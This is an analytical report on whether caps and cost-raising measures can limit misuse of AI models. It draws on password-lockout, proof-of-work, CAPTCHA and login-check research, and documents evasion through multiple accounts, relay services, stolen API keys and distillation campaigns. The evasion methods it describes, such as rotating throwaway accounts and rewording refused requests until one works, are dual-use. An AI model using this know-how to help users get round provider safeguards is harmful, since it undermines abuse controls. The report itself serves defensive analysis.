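Users could also become habituated to AI warnings faster than they did to Twitter's prompts, nearly all of which were justified, because serious misuse of AI models is rarer. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags one harmless request in 1,000. It would flag about 11 of every 10,000 requests, and 10 of those would be harmless. Honest users would see most of the warnings and would have good reason to dismiss them.

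A provider could treat anyone who clicks through the prompt as more suspicious, but one click is weak evidence. If 69% of careless users continue, as on Twitter, and 95% of determined ones do, then a click raises the odds that a user is determined rather than careless by a factor of only about 1.4. Five clicks in a row would raise the odds about fivefold if each choice were independent. But careless users click through more often as they get used to the prompt, so the real figure would be lower.

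## Have measures that raise attackers' costs worked in computer security?

Making it slow or expensive to break into an account might stop an attacker whom a warning would be unlikely to deter. Engineers have tried this for decades against password guessers, spammers and account thieves. Extra login checks and limits on password guesses have worked well against attackers who target many accounts at once. Other measures have done worse. Calculations showed that a plan to require computing time for each email would not work, and attackers can now get the puzzles on sign-up pages solved for a fraction of a cent each.

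### Limits on password guesses

Many websites lock an account for a while after a few wrong passwords. *Do Strong Web Passwords Accomplish Anything?* (Florêncio, Herley and Coskun, 2007) considers a bank that uses six-digit PINs and locks an account for 24 hours after three wrong guesses. In ten years an attacker would get 3 × 365 × 10 = 10,950 guesses, a 1.1% chance of finding the right PIN among a million. The bank would notice the failed logins long before then. Without the limit, a program making 1,000 guesses a second would try every PIN in 17 minutes.

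The bank counts guesses against the victim's account, wherever they come from, so using more computers doesn't help this attacker. The limit can therefore protect even a weak secret.

NIST's current login standard sets a looser limit of 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. NIST chose 100 to balance that risk against the trouble of restoring access for people who lock themselves out. But people don't choose passwords at random. The blog Ride the Lightning describes research in China and the UK in which an attacker who knew some of a user's personal details had a 1 in 5 chance of guessing that user's password within 100 tries.

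Attackers who don't care whose account they get have an easier option, called password spraying. They try a few common passwords on a very large number of accounts. Suppose the bank has 10 million customers. An attacker who tries one PIN on each account can expect ten break-ins, and no account records more than one failure. The average number of tries per break-in is

tries = *U* × *P* / *N*

where *U* is the number of possible usernames, *P* the number of possible passwords and *N* the number of real accounts. If every possible username belongs to a customer, *U* equals *N* and the attacker needs a million tries. If the usernames are US Social Security numbers and only 1 in 100 belongs to a customer, the attacker needs 100 million. Florêncio and colleagues therefore recommended longer usernames instead of longer passwords, since customers can safely write a username on a note stuck to the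 screen.

Spraying is much more productive against real passwords. *Science of guessing* estimates that they provide less than 10 bits of security against it, as if each user had picked at random from a list of fewer than 1,024 passwords. At that rate, one guess at each of 10 million accounts would open roughly 10,000 of them rather than ten.

Spraying also suits patient attackers with many internet addresses. The state-backed group Midnight Blizzard used it to get into an old test account at Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the group targeted a limited number of accounts, made few enough attempts to avoid lockouts, and sent them through home internet connections to hide where they came from. Microsoft has also tracked attackers using CovertNetwork-1658, its name for a network of hijacked home and small-office devices.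 These attackers had thousands of addresses available, and in about 80% of cases they tried each account only once a day.

Spraying and other password guessing still make up more than 97% of identity-based attacks, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. That figure includes failed attacks, so it doesn't mean that limits on login attempts have failed. The limits still make it hard to guess a decent password on one chosen account. Spraying gets attackers into only the accounts that happen to have weak passwords, and those may be worth little.

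Attackers can also use lockouts to keep customers out of their own accounts. Florêncio and colleagues give the example of the investment company Fidelity, which had about 30 million customers. If it locked accounts after three failed logins, anyone with a full list of usernames could lock out every customer by making 90 million bad attempts. They suggest doubling the wait after each failure, so that the 25th brings a delay of more than a year. They would keep a separate count for places where the customer has logged in before, so that an attacker's failures don't delay a customer logging in from home.

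### Computational postage for email

Spam doesn't produce failed logins on a victim's account that a service could count, so researchers looked for ways to make sending it harder. Dwork and Naor, in *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992), proposed requiring anyone who wants to use a shared resource to first compute something moderately hard. A person sending a few emails would barely notice, but a spammer sending millions would run out of computing time.

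The best-known version is Hashcash, which works as follows:

1. The sender's computer writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the time and a number.
2. It puts the line through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random.
3. If the string starts with the required number of zeros, the computer attaches the line to the email. If not, it changes the number and tries again.
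4. The recipient's computer runs the hash function once to check the result.

Each extra zero doubles the sender's work. With 20 zeros, the sender needs about a million tries on average, while the recipient needs only one. Including the address and the time stops a spammer from reusing a solution for many people.

To work out how long the puzzle should take, Laurie and Clayton first estimated how many emails honest people send. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), they calculated from industry figures for mid-2004 that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

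They then considered a spammer who buys ordinary PCs. Each costs about $1 a day for hardware, electricity and an internet connection, and the spammer wants to earn another $1 a day from each one. At the market price of 0.005 cents per email, each PC has to send 40,000 emails a day. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a puzzle that takes just over 2 seconds per email would make the business unprofitable.

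But if spam became scarcer, its price could rise. Spammers had previously charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, and some advertisers could afford that. About 0.003% of recipients bought something, so advertising cost $33 per sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents per email, a spammer would need to send only 2,000 emails a day from each PC, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to limit each PC to that number.

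Most spammers, however, used other people's computers instead of buying their own, often by infecting them with a virus. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines and that the aim was to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day. Each hijacked machine could then send no more than 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. The average legitimate user's computer would spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles for its 60 emails.

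Averages also hide the people who send far more. Laurie and Clayton checked one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider:

| How spammers get computers | Time per puzzle | Honest customers over the daily limit | Honest customers over the hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They buy them | 43 seconds | 0.62% | 5% |
| They hijack a million | 346 seconds | 1.56% | 13% |

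The daily figure for bought computers allows for honest senders whose machines are up to four times slower than the spammer's. The hourly figures are higher because many people switch on a computer just before they send their email, whereas a spammer's machines can solve puzzles all night.

The data came from one provider on one day, and the global figures were rough. But the proposal could work only if honest and criminal use differed by many orders of magnitude, and Laurie and Clayton found that they differed by a factor of between four and eight. Cutting spam to one email in 1,000, instead of one in 100, would have required a puzzle that took nearly an hour to solve.

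Puzzles are meant to deter spam by raising *c*, the cost per message in the profit formula. Spammers can defeat the scheme by solving the puzzles on hijacked computers, which hardly changes their own *c* but leaves honest senders bearing the full increase. The owner of a hijacked computer may never notice, since the puzzles can run in the background while the machine is idle.

Supporters replied that not every sender needed to do the same amount of computation. Adam Back, who invented Hashcash, pointed to a system that required a puzzle only for the first contact between two people. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that such changes might alter the result but would add a lot of complexity, and that puzzles still could not be a complete solution, given the figures. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, later proposed requiring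 puzzles only for mail that a filter flags as likely spam.

Camp and Liu combined puzzles with a reputation for each computer. According to CircleID, most computers on the internet send no mail directly, and when a new one starts, there is a more than 95% chance that it is sending spam. Giving newcomers hard puzzles would therefore affect few honest senders. However, a hijacked computer with a good reputation could send spam by solving only easy puzzles until its reputation fell.

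These replies keep the idea workable by adding a judgement about who is suspicious. A filter that can judge this fairly well could also block the message, so the puzzle matters mainly for doubtful cases. Dwork's own view is unclear. CircleID reports that she agreed hijacked machines had made the idea unusable, but Clayton, in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (2018), remembers her as positive about it when they debated it in 2004.

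### CAPTCHAs and the people paid to solve them

CAPTCHAs are puzzles, such as reading distorted letters, that websites use mostly to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk. The obvious way around them is to pay people to solve them.

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), studied the trade in human CAPTCHA solving by becoming customers of eight services and working undercover for two. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per 1,000 puzzles. The service's software sent each picture to a worker, often in China, India or another low-wage country, and returned the answer. All but one of the services got 86% to 89% right, and half the answers arrived within 14 seconds. Competition quickly pushed workers' pay down, from a common rate of $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007 to 50 cents for some workers by 2010.

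Software could also solve CAPTCHAs, but it struggled to compete with human workers. The owner of one solving service had tried it and called it "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues tested one program on reCaptcha, a widely used CAPTCHA, and it solved 30% of the early 2008 puzzles and 18% of the late 2009 ones. The puzzles then changed again, and nobody updated the program. A solver that cost $10,000 to write would need 20 million correct answers before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per 1,000, and websites could usually change the puzzle before then.

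By 2010, a CAPTCHA was in effect a charge of about a tenth of a cent per account. Using Kanich and colleagues' estimate that spam earned roughly $0.00001 per email, Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a spammer had to send about 100 messages from a new webmail account to recover the cost of its CAPTCHA. Spammers therefore lose money if a website closes their accounts before the hundredth message. The limit works only if each account costs something, since a spammer could otherwise keep opening new ones. The CAPTCHA also needs the limit, because one payment would otherwise cover millions of messages.

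The charge is trivial for more lucrative crimes. In the earlier example of a scam that earns a cent per message, one message covers the cost of solving ten CAPTCHAs. Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* makes the fair point that cheap solving doesn't make CAPTCHAs useless, since they still raise the cost of abuse. The data to show whether this small charge deters enough people may not exist.

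Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with those that earlier papers reported for software:

| Type | Human time | Human accuracy | Software time | Software accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA tick-box | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | Under 1 s | 99.8% |
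| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest sliding puzzle | 28–30 s | Unknown | 5.3 s | 96% |

Some of the figures for human accuracy are unreliable. For distorted text, "accuracy" means how often people agreed with each other, and agreement rises by about 20 percentage points if capitalization is ignored. The tick-box range matches the share of participants to whom Google showed only a tick-box, so it may not measure mistakes. But wherever Searles and colleagues could compare the two, software was at least as accurate as people and usually faster.

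Those software results predate the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026, so they are better read as a minimum for what software can solve now. Motoyama and colleagues had argued that websites held the advantage because each new puzzle forced attackers to write a new program, and they warned that a technological breakthrough could reverse this. A model that can look at a screen and follow written instructions removes much of that advantage, because the attacker can give it an unfamiliar puzzle without writing a new program. If a puzzle takes 1,000 tokens at $1 per million, solving 1,000 puzzles costs $1, the same as the cheapest human services in 2010. This is a particular problem for providers of AI models, because the attackers they want to keep out may already have a good solver from elsewhere.

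CAPTCHAs also take up honest users' time and try their patience. In a separate test, Searles and colleagues asked 574 paid participants to solve ten CAPTCHAs in a row, and 30% quit before the end. Those who met the CAPTCHAs while filling in account forms were 120% more likely to quit than those who had signed up to solve them. Normal websites require far fewer than ten, so a single CAPTCHA would make a smaller share of users quit.

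### Extra login checks

A login check can require something that hired workers can't supply. When a login looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country, Google may ask the user for more than the password, such as a tap on a prompt sent to their phone, a code from a text message, or the answer to a question about the account.

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how well 14 types of such checks worked at Google. It looked back at 300,000 checks shown to bots, 50,867 shown to phishers, who trick people into revealing their passwords, and 453 from targeted attacks on 214 accounts. The table gives the proportion of checks that the attackers failed.

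| Check | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap a prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code texted to the owner's phone | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Enter a code sent to the owner's backup email | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Enter a code texted to any phone | 100% | 45% | Too few cases |
| Give the owner's recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Give the owner's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
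| Give the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

The groups had such different results because they had different information and spent different amounts of effort on each victim. A bot usually has only a password from a leaked list and moves on when the site requires more, so even a weak question stops it. Asking for the recovery email address was the exception, probably because leaked lists often include it.

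A phisher can ask the victim for whatever the site requires. A fake login page that collects a password can also collect a phone number, and it can pass on a texted code before the code expires. Phishers therefore answered simple questions easily, but they did badly when the victims didn't know the answer either. Asking for the date the owner created the account stopped 91% of phishing attempts, and 70% of the dates that phishers did supply were wrong.

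The prompt on a phone probably protects better than a texted code because it shows the login's location and device type, so the victim may notice that something is wrong. Targeted attackers, who can spend longer persuading one person, got past texted codes 24% of the time, compared with 4% for bulk phishers. The targeted samples are small, though, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points for texted codes and more than 20 for the recovery email address.

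Security keys gave the best protection. These small devices check a website's address before they respond, so a fake page can't pass the check, however convincing it looks. The keys stopped every attack in the data, including two targeted ones, but there were few cases of any kind.

Google's system as a whole blocked over 99.99% of break-in attempts by bots and 92% of those that began with phishing. The figure for bots may be too high. Google identified them with its own detection software, which it also uses to help decide which logins are suspicious, so the sample may have missed the bots that are best at hiding. Some bots may also have been used only to test whether a password was valid, and so never tried to pass the check.

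Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) gives a similar figure, stating that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. Since nearly all of those attacks are password guessing, the average is little evidence of how well the measure works against someone determined to get into a particular account. Multifactor authentication might still have stopped Midnight Blizzard, because the test account that the group broke into didn't have it.

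The checks also stop honest people. Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when they met a check, although 97% got into their account soon afterwards. In one experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them, and Google (2019) gives this as a reason for not checking every login. Checking only suspicious logins puts most of the burden on attackers. Charging postage only on suspicious email followed the same logic, but a login check has the advantage that it usually stops attackers without locking out the account's owner.

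### Which conditions hold for a model provider?

The successful measures put the limit on the target. An attacker can rent more computers or hire more puzzle solvers, but can't create a second copy of the victim's bank account or phone. In Doerfler's table, a code texted to any phone stopped 45% of phishing attempts, while a code texted to the owner's phone stopped 96%. Google chose the check based on what it knew about each account, so the two groups of victims weren't identical, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

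A usage cap on a model limits the account making the requests, which the attacker usually owns, rather than the target. The target is a company's network or a person with savings, and the provider can't limit how often either is attacked. If ten accounts each write one scam message to the same pensioner, each uses almost none of its allowance.

Providers could try to count activity by target, using a classifier that might identify the organisation a hacking request concerns and add up the requests across all accounts. This would fail whenever attackers hid the name, and it would also catch security firms testing their own clients. Counting by target is more promising when the target is the model itself, for example when many accounts try different wordings of the same forbidden request. But a limit shared by everyone has the same weakness as the lockout at Fidelity, because a troublemaker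 could use it up and block legitimate researchers.

These measures also work only if attackers can't shift the burden to other people. Spammers passed postage on to the owners of hijacked computers, and phishers get their victims to complete the login checks. Attackers who use stolen API keys similarly burden AI companies' customers. Model providers can apply the login research directly to chat accounts, where extra checks make takeovers harder. These checks are less useful for API keys, because software running unattended can't approve a prompt on a phone.

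Low profit per attempt is the condition most likely to hold. It holds for AI-written material that earns very little per item, as spam does, but not for extortion or espionage.

Raising attackers' costs works only if harmful use is much heavier than honest use. Email postage failed because it didn't meet this condition, which is also the one that caps on AI models most clearly fail to meet. Hardly any honest person gets a password wrong 100 times in a row, so a limit of 100 rarely affects them. With AI models, the honest user is often the heavier one. The fake journalists' articles described earlier would have cost about a dollar to generate, while one legitimate subscriber to Claude Code used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model time. Any cap on total use low enough to stop the articles would also have blocked that subscriber.

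A closer equivalent of the password limit would count failed requests instead of total use. The provider could suspend an account after, say, 20 requests that the model refuses or a classifier flags as seriously harmful. Most honest users would never get near that number, even with heavy use, although security researchers and novelists might. If each rewording of a forbidden request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker has about a 2% chance of succeeding within 20 tries. The limit wouldn't stop harmful requests that look innocent, and an attacker could reset the count by opening a new account.

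## How do people get around a cap by using many accounts?

People can get around a cap by spreading their activity over many accounts so that none exceeds it. Computer scientists call the general problem a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. This happens with AI models on a very large scale, though avoiding the cap is often not the only reason.

### What extra accounts cost

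A person with *K* accounts, each allowing *q* queries, can make *Kq* queries. In the earlier example, the cap was 50 tries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. Twenty accounts restore the full 1,000 tries and raise the chance of at least one success from 4.9% to 63%.

The attacker pays for *K* accounts, plus replacements for any that the provider bans. Suppose that after each query there is a probability *h* that the provider closes the account. The average number of queries an account delivers is then

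queries per account = (1 − (1 − *h*)^*q*) / *h*

If each account is capped at 50 queries (*q*) and each query has a 1% chance of getting the account shut down (*h*), an attacker gets 39.5 queries from an account on average. Making 1,000 tries then takes about 26 accounts, compared with 20 if none were shut down. If *h* is 10%, an account lasts for about ten queries and the attacker needs about 101 accounts.

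How much multiple accounts weaken a cap depends on the price of an account, which has long been low. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, at prices from 1 to 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents.

Many services now require a phone number, and sellers rent those out too. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of receiving a verification text for a new account on hundreds of websites and apps. In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 for a Japanese number, 26 cents for an American one and 10 cents for a British one. These prices cover only the phone check, so a buyer who wants a paid plan still has to pay for it or steal it.

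Criminals also sell accounts that already have a paid plan. Underground sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off, according to a Chinese-language article by Long on the news site Wallstreetcn, which relays a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group. The official top plans cost up to $200 a month, so a $200 plan would cost $6 at the largest discount.

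The table applies these prices to the attacker who wants 1,000 tries under a cap of 50 per account.

| Price per account | No bans (20 accounts) | 1% chance of a ban per query (26 accounts) | 10% chance of a ban per query (101 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (a British phone check) | $2.00 | $2.60 | $10.10 |
| $6 (a $200 plan at 97% off) | $120 | $156 | $606 |
| $200 (the same plan at full price) | $4,000 | $5,200 | $20,200 |

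Some sellers promise to replace an account for free if the AI company bans it. A buyer who trusts that promise can expect to pay the price in the "no bans" column, because the seller covers the cost of bans.

None of these sums would deter someone who expects to extort $50,000 from a company, but some could deter a bulk scammer. In the earlier example, the scammer made 0.9 cents of profit per message. An account that allows 50 messages is therefore worth 45 cents to the scammer, who would buy it for 10 cents but not for $6. An account that allows 500,000 messages is worth $4,500, more than any price in the table. A cap can stop this scammer only if the profit from an account's allowance is less than the price of the account.

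Extra accounts can save an attacker money if each one comes with free use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who subsidise their operations by repeatedly signing up for free trials. One group with links to China tried to use a program that registers premium accounts, passes the puzzle and phone checks, and cancels immediately. Lowering the free allowance would make these attackers open more accounts but would not necessarily cost them more money.

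*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the average underground price of AI accounts more than doubled this year. Google's researchers also saw a sharp rise in demand, which would raise prices by itself, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that providers have made accounts harder to get.

### Why sign-up checks don't prove that two accounts are two people

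John Douceur of Microsoft Research explained in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why systems struggle to stop people from using many accounts. He studied peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers share a job, such as storing files, with no company in charge. Each computer receives only messages from the others and has to determine from them whether two names belong to two machines or one.

The network could test every newcomer with a task that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so someone with 100 times that machine's resources can pass 100 tests at once under 100 names. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one and create an unlimited number of names.

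Existing members could vouch for newcomers instead. This fails once an attacker controls enough identities to meet the vouching requirement, because those identities can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions, such as all participants having nearly equal resources and being tested at the same time.

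An AI company is a central authority over its own accounts, so Douceur's result doesn't prove that it must fail. But the company has this advantage only if it knows who is behind each account, and an email address or a rented phone number doesn't reveal that.

Without that knowledge, sign-up checks work much like Douceur's tests. A CAPTCHA tests a newcomer only once, so one worker can solve thousands in a row and accumulate accounts. A monthly fee is a better test because the attacker has to keep paying for every account. But someone with 20 times the budget of the poorest paying customer can still pass for 20 customers.

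### Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

The largest documented cases involve illicit distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

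| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, use of software tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and coordination of tools |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and in some cases evidence from other firms that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. The technical details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within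 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through relay services, which resell access through accounts they control. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, but Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If it had 500, each handled about 6,800, and the other two companies averaged roughly 560 per account. These averages also combine accounts that Anthropic closed early with accounts that lasted, and the relay accounts did work for other customers too. Anthropic doesn't state how long each campaign ran, so the figures can't be converted into a daily rate to compare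 with a daily cap.

Ordinary API caps don't explain why the companies used so many accounts. On Anthropic's Start tier, 6,800 exchanges would take less than two minutes if the answers were short enough. If each exchange used 2,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, it would cost two cents, and all 16 million would cost $320,000, or 640 monthly allowances of $500. The companies had nearly 40 times that many accounts.

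Some accounts may have had much lower limits than the Start tier, and others were probably spares in case of bans. The companies also needed false identities to get around the regional ban, no matter how high the cap was. The campaigns therefore show that a well-funded organisation can get thousands of accounts, but they give little evidence of how much a cap slowed the companies down.

These are also one company's findings about its competitors, and Anthropic uses them in the same post to argue for US controls on chip exports. The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo in April 2026 about "industrial-scale campaigns" that used proxy accounts to evade detection. The Chinese embassy,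 speaking for China's government and not for the companies, called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

### How hard each account works

Anthropic has since reported more campaigns. For several, it gives the number of accounts and the period, so readers can calculate a daily rate.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
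| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | Ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The Zhipu figure covers only requests that cleaned up Claude's recorded reasoning for training. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period, so its accounts may have sent more requests than the table suggests. The Moonshot figure covers requests from customers who thought they were using the company's Kimi model, but whose requests Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude.

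A cap of 50 exchanges a day would have made Alibaba's campaign much harder, because at its peak the company would have needed about 60,000 accounts instead of 3,500. The same cap would not have affected Xiaomi or Moonshot if they spread their requests evenly. It would also have stopped any programmer whose coding agent sends a few hundred requests a day.

Alibaba was also ready for bans. It used two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Between May and July it collected over 151 million exchanges, more than nine times as many as the three companies in the February report combined.

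Google has seen campaigns of a similar size against its own models. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that some sent more than 100 million prompts and used thousands of stolen or fraudulent accounts.

Fraudsters use many accounts too. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps where Claude played most of the profiles users could match with. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these invented personalities talking to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy more messages to keep the conversation going. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time. At 2,000 tokens per message and $10 per million tokens, they would have cost about $47,000, which would take 95 monthly allowances of $500 to cover.

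A cap should in principle work best against this kind of fraud, but the studio got around the limits by rotating through many throwaway accounts, most of them connected to Chinese relay services. The per-account cap did not keep the operation small, though Anthropic eventually banned the accounts.

### Relay services and other routes

In September 2026, three US agencies issued an advisory about distillation that describes how the companies reach American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the name Zhipu uses outside China. According to the agencies, these companies use:

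- the AI developers' own APIs
- cloud companies that host the same models
- aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one service and automatically hide details about the user
- relay services, known in China as "transfer stations"
- premium subscriptions, which they buy in bulk and share among teams of programmers.

The companies spread their requests over several routes and switch automatically when one stops working. This weakens a cap even if the AI developer correctly identifies every direct customer. If the developer and three cloud companies each count usage separately, one customer can get four allowances without opening a second account with any of them.

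Relay services are easy to find. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to models including Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly on shopping and messaging apps, take payment in yuan, and forward customers' requests through accounts they hold abroad.

A relay pools many accounts and sells access to them, giving each customer a separate key. The AI company sees only the relay, not its customers. Suppose a relay has 200 accounts, each capped at 50 queries a day, so it can sell 10,000 queries a day. If one customer sends 1,000 harmful queries and the relay spreads them evenly, each account carries only five, mixed in with other customers' requests, and none has to exceed its cap.

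A lower cap would still hurt the relay, which would need more accounts to serve the same customers and would have to raise its prices or accept less profit. Higher prices might drive away customers who came for cheap tokens, but they would matter much less to someone who needs 1,000 queries for a profitable crime.

The relay market also resells allowances that honest customers don't use. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists resellers of unused quotas among the market's participants, along with account farms, suppliers of phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create fake credentials. Caps are usually high enough that most customers never reach them, which leaves plenty of capacity to resell.

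The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning, and its count later grew to more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026). Some of the growth may reflect further scanning rather than new relays. Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two free programs by the same developer. Neither number measures how many accounts or customers are involved, because one relay can pool many accounts and serve many people.

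Team Cymru also measured traffic at a cluster of 304 relays in the United States. Over eight days, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent them about 14 terabytes of data. Seventeen of the relays connected directly to Anthropic's API and sent it 58 times as much data as they received. Large-scale automated querying could produce that ratio, but so could ordinary programming, since a coding agent may send a model long files and get short commands back. The researchers couldn't see the requests, so they couldn't tell how many were harmful.

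Many relay customers probably have no harmful purpose. Willison (2026) describes buyers who want cheap tokens or live where the models aren't sold, and only some who collect data for distillation. The relays keep prices low by abusing free trials, sending requests through companies' unprotected customer service chatbots, and sometimes paying with stolen cards. Customers with no harmful purpose therefore fund a network that attackers can also use.

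### Stolen keys and other people's allowances

An attacker who steals access gets an allowance that somebody else has already earned. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after the large language models behind most chatbots. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, draws on cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's security company. Attackers ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day for some victims, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. LLMjacking has cost some businesses up to $1 million, according to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

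Okta, which sells login security, has collected similar cases. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a software architect who got an unexpected $25,000 bill and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. The million-dollar losses in the Google and Okta reports may be the same case. Somebody noticed and reported each of these incidents, so they are likely to be larger than a typical theft.

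One API key stolen from a big customer can replace hundreds of small accounts. Anthropic's Scale tier allows $200,000 of use a month, as much as 400 accounts on the Start tier combined. The thief also doesn't need to pass a sign-up check or build up a payment history.

Thieves now collect such keys in bulk. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reported that Google found a server managing over 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets, some of them for AI services. A criminal group that breaks into software packages also gathers logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

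Some of this access is sold through what look like ordinary subscriptions. A service called Jet Night sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys, though that belief is not proof. The plan removes the customer's cap, at least until the keys stop working.

Spending caps do help the owners of stolen keys. A thief who takes a key with a $500 monthly limit can spend no more than $500 that month, and the owner may notice when the service stops. A thief spending $100,000 a day would take two days to reach a $200,000 limit. A company that needs only $2,000 of model use a month could therefore protect itself, and make its key less useful to attackers, by setting its own limit well below its provider's maximum.

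## Can a limit be tied to a person or organisation instead of an account?

To make it harder to get around a limit with multiple accounts, providers can require something scarce for each new account, such as a phone number or a passport. They can also work out which accounts belong to the same person or organisation and count their use together. But both methods identify whoever opened an account, who may not be the person sending the requests.

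### Phone numbers

A phone check confirms that the person opening an account can receive a message at a given number. The provider can then look up what kind of number it is. Twilio, which sells such checks, says in its *Account Security Best Practices* that a lookup can tell whether a number is mobile, landline or internet-based, and whether it is on a contract or pay-as-you-go. Yahoo rejected internet numbers, which are easier to get.

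Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, studied how criminals get past phone checks. Over ten months they bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts, and Google gave them a random sample of 300,000 more. Without a phone check, a seller needed little more than a solved CAPTCHA and an email address for each account. The researchers' slides list prices of 70 cents for 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs and $5 to $8 for 1,000 email accounts, so the two together cost less than a cent per account. Phone-verified accounts were 10 to 100 times more expensive.

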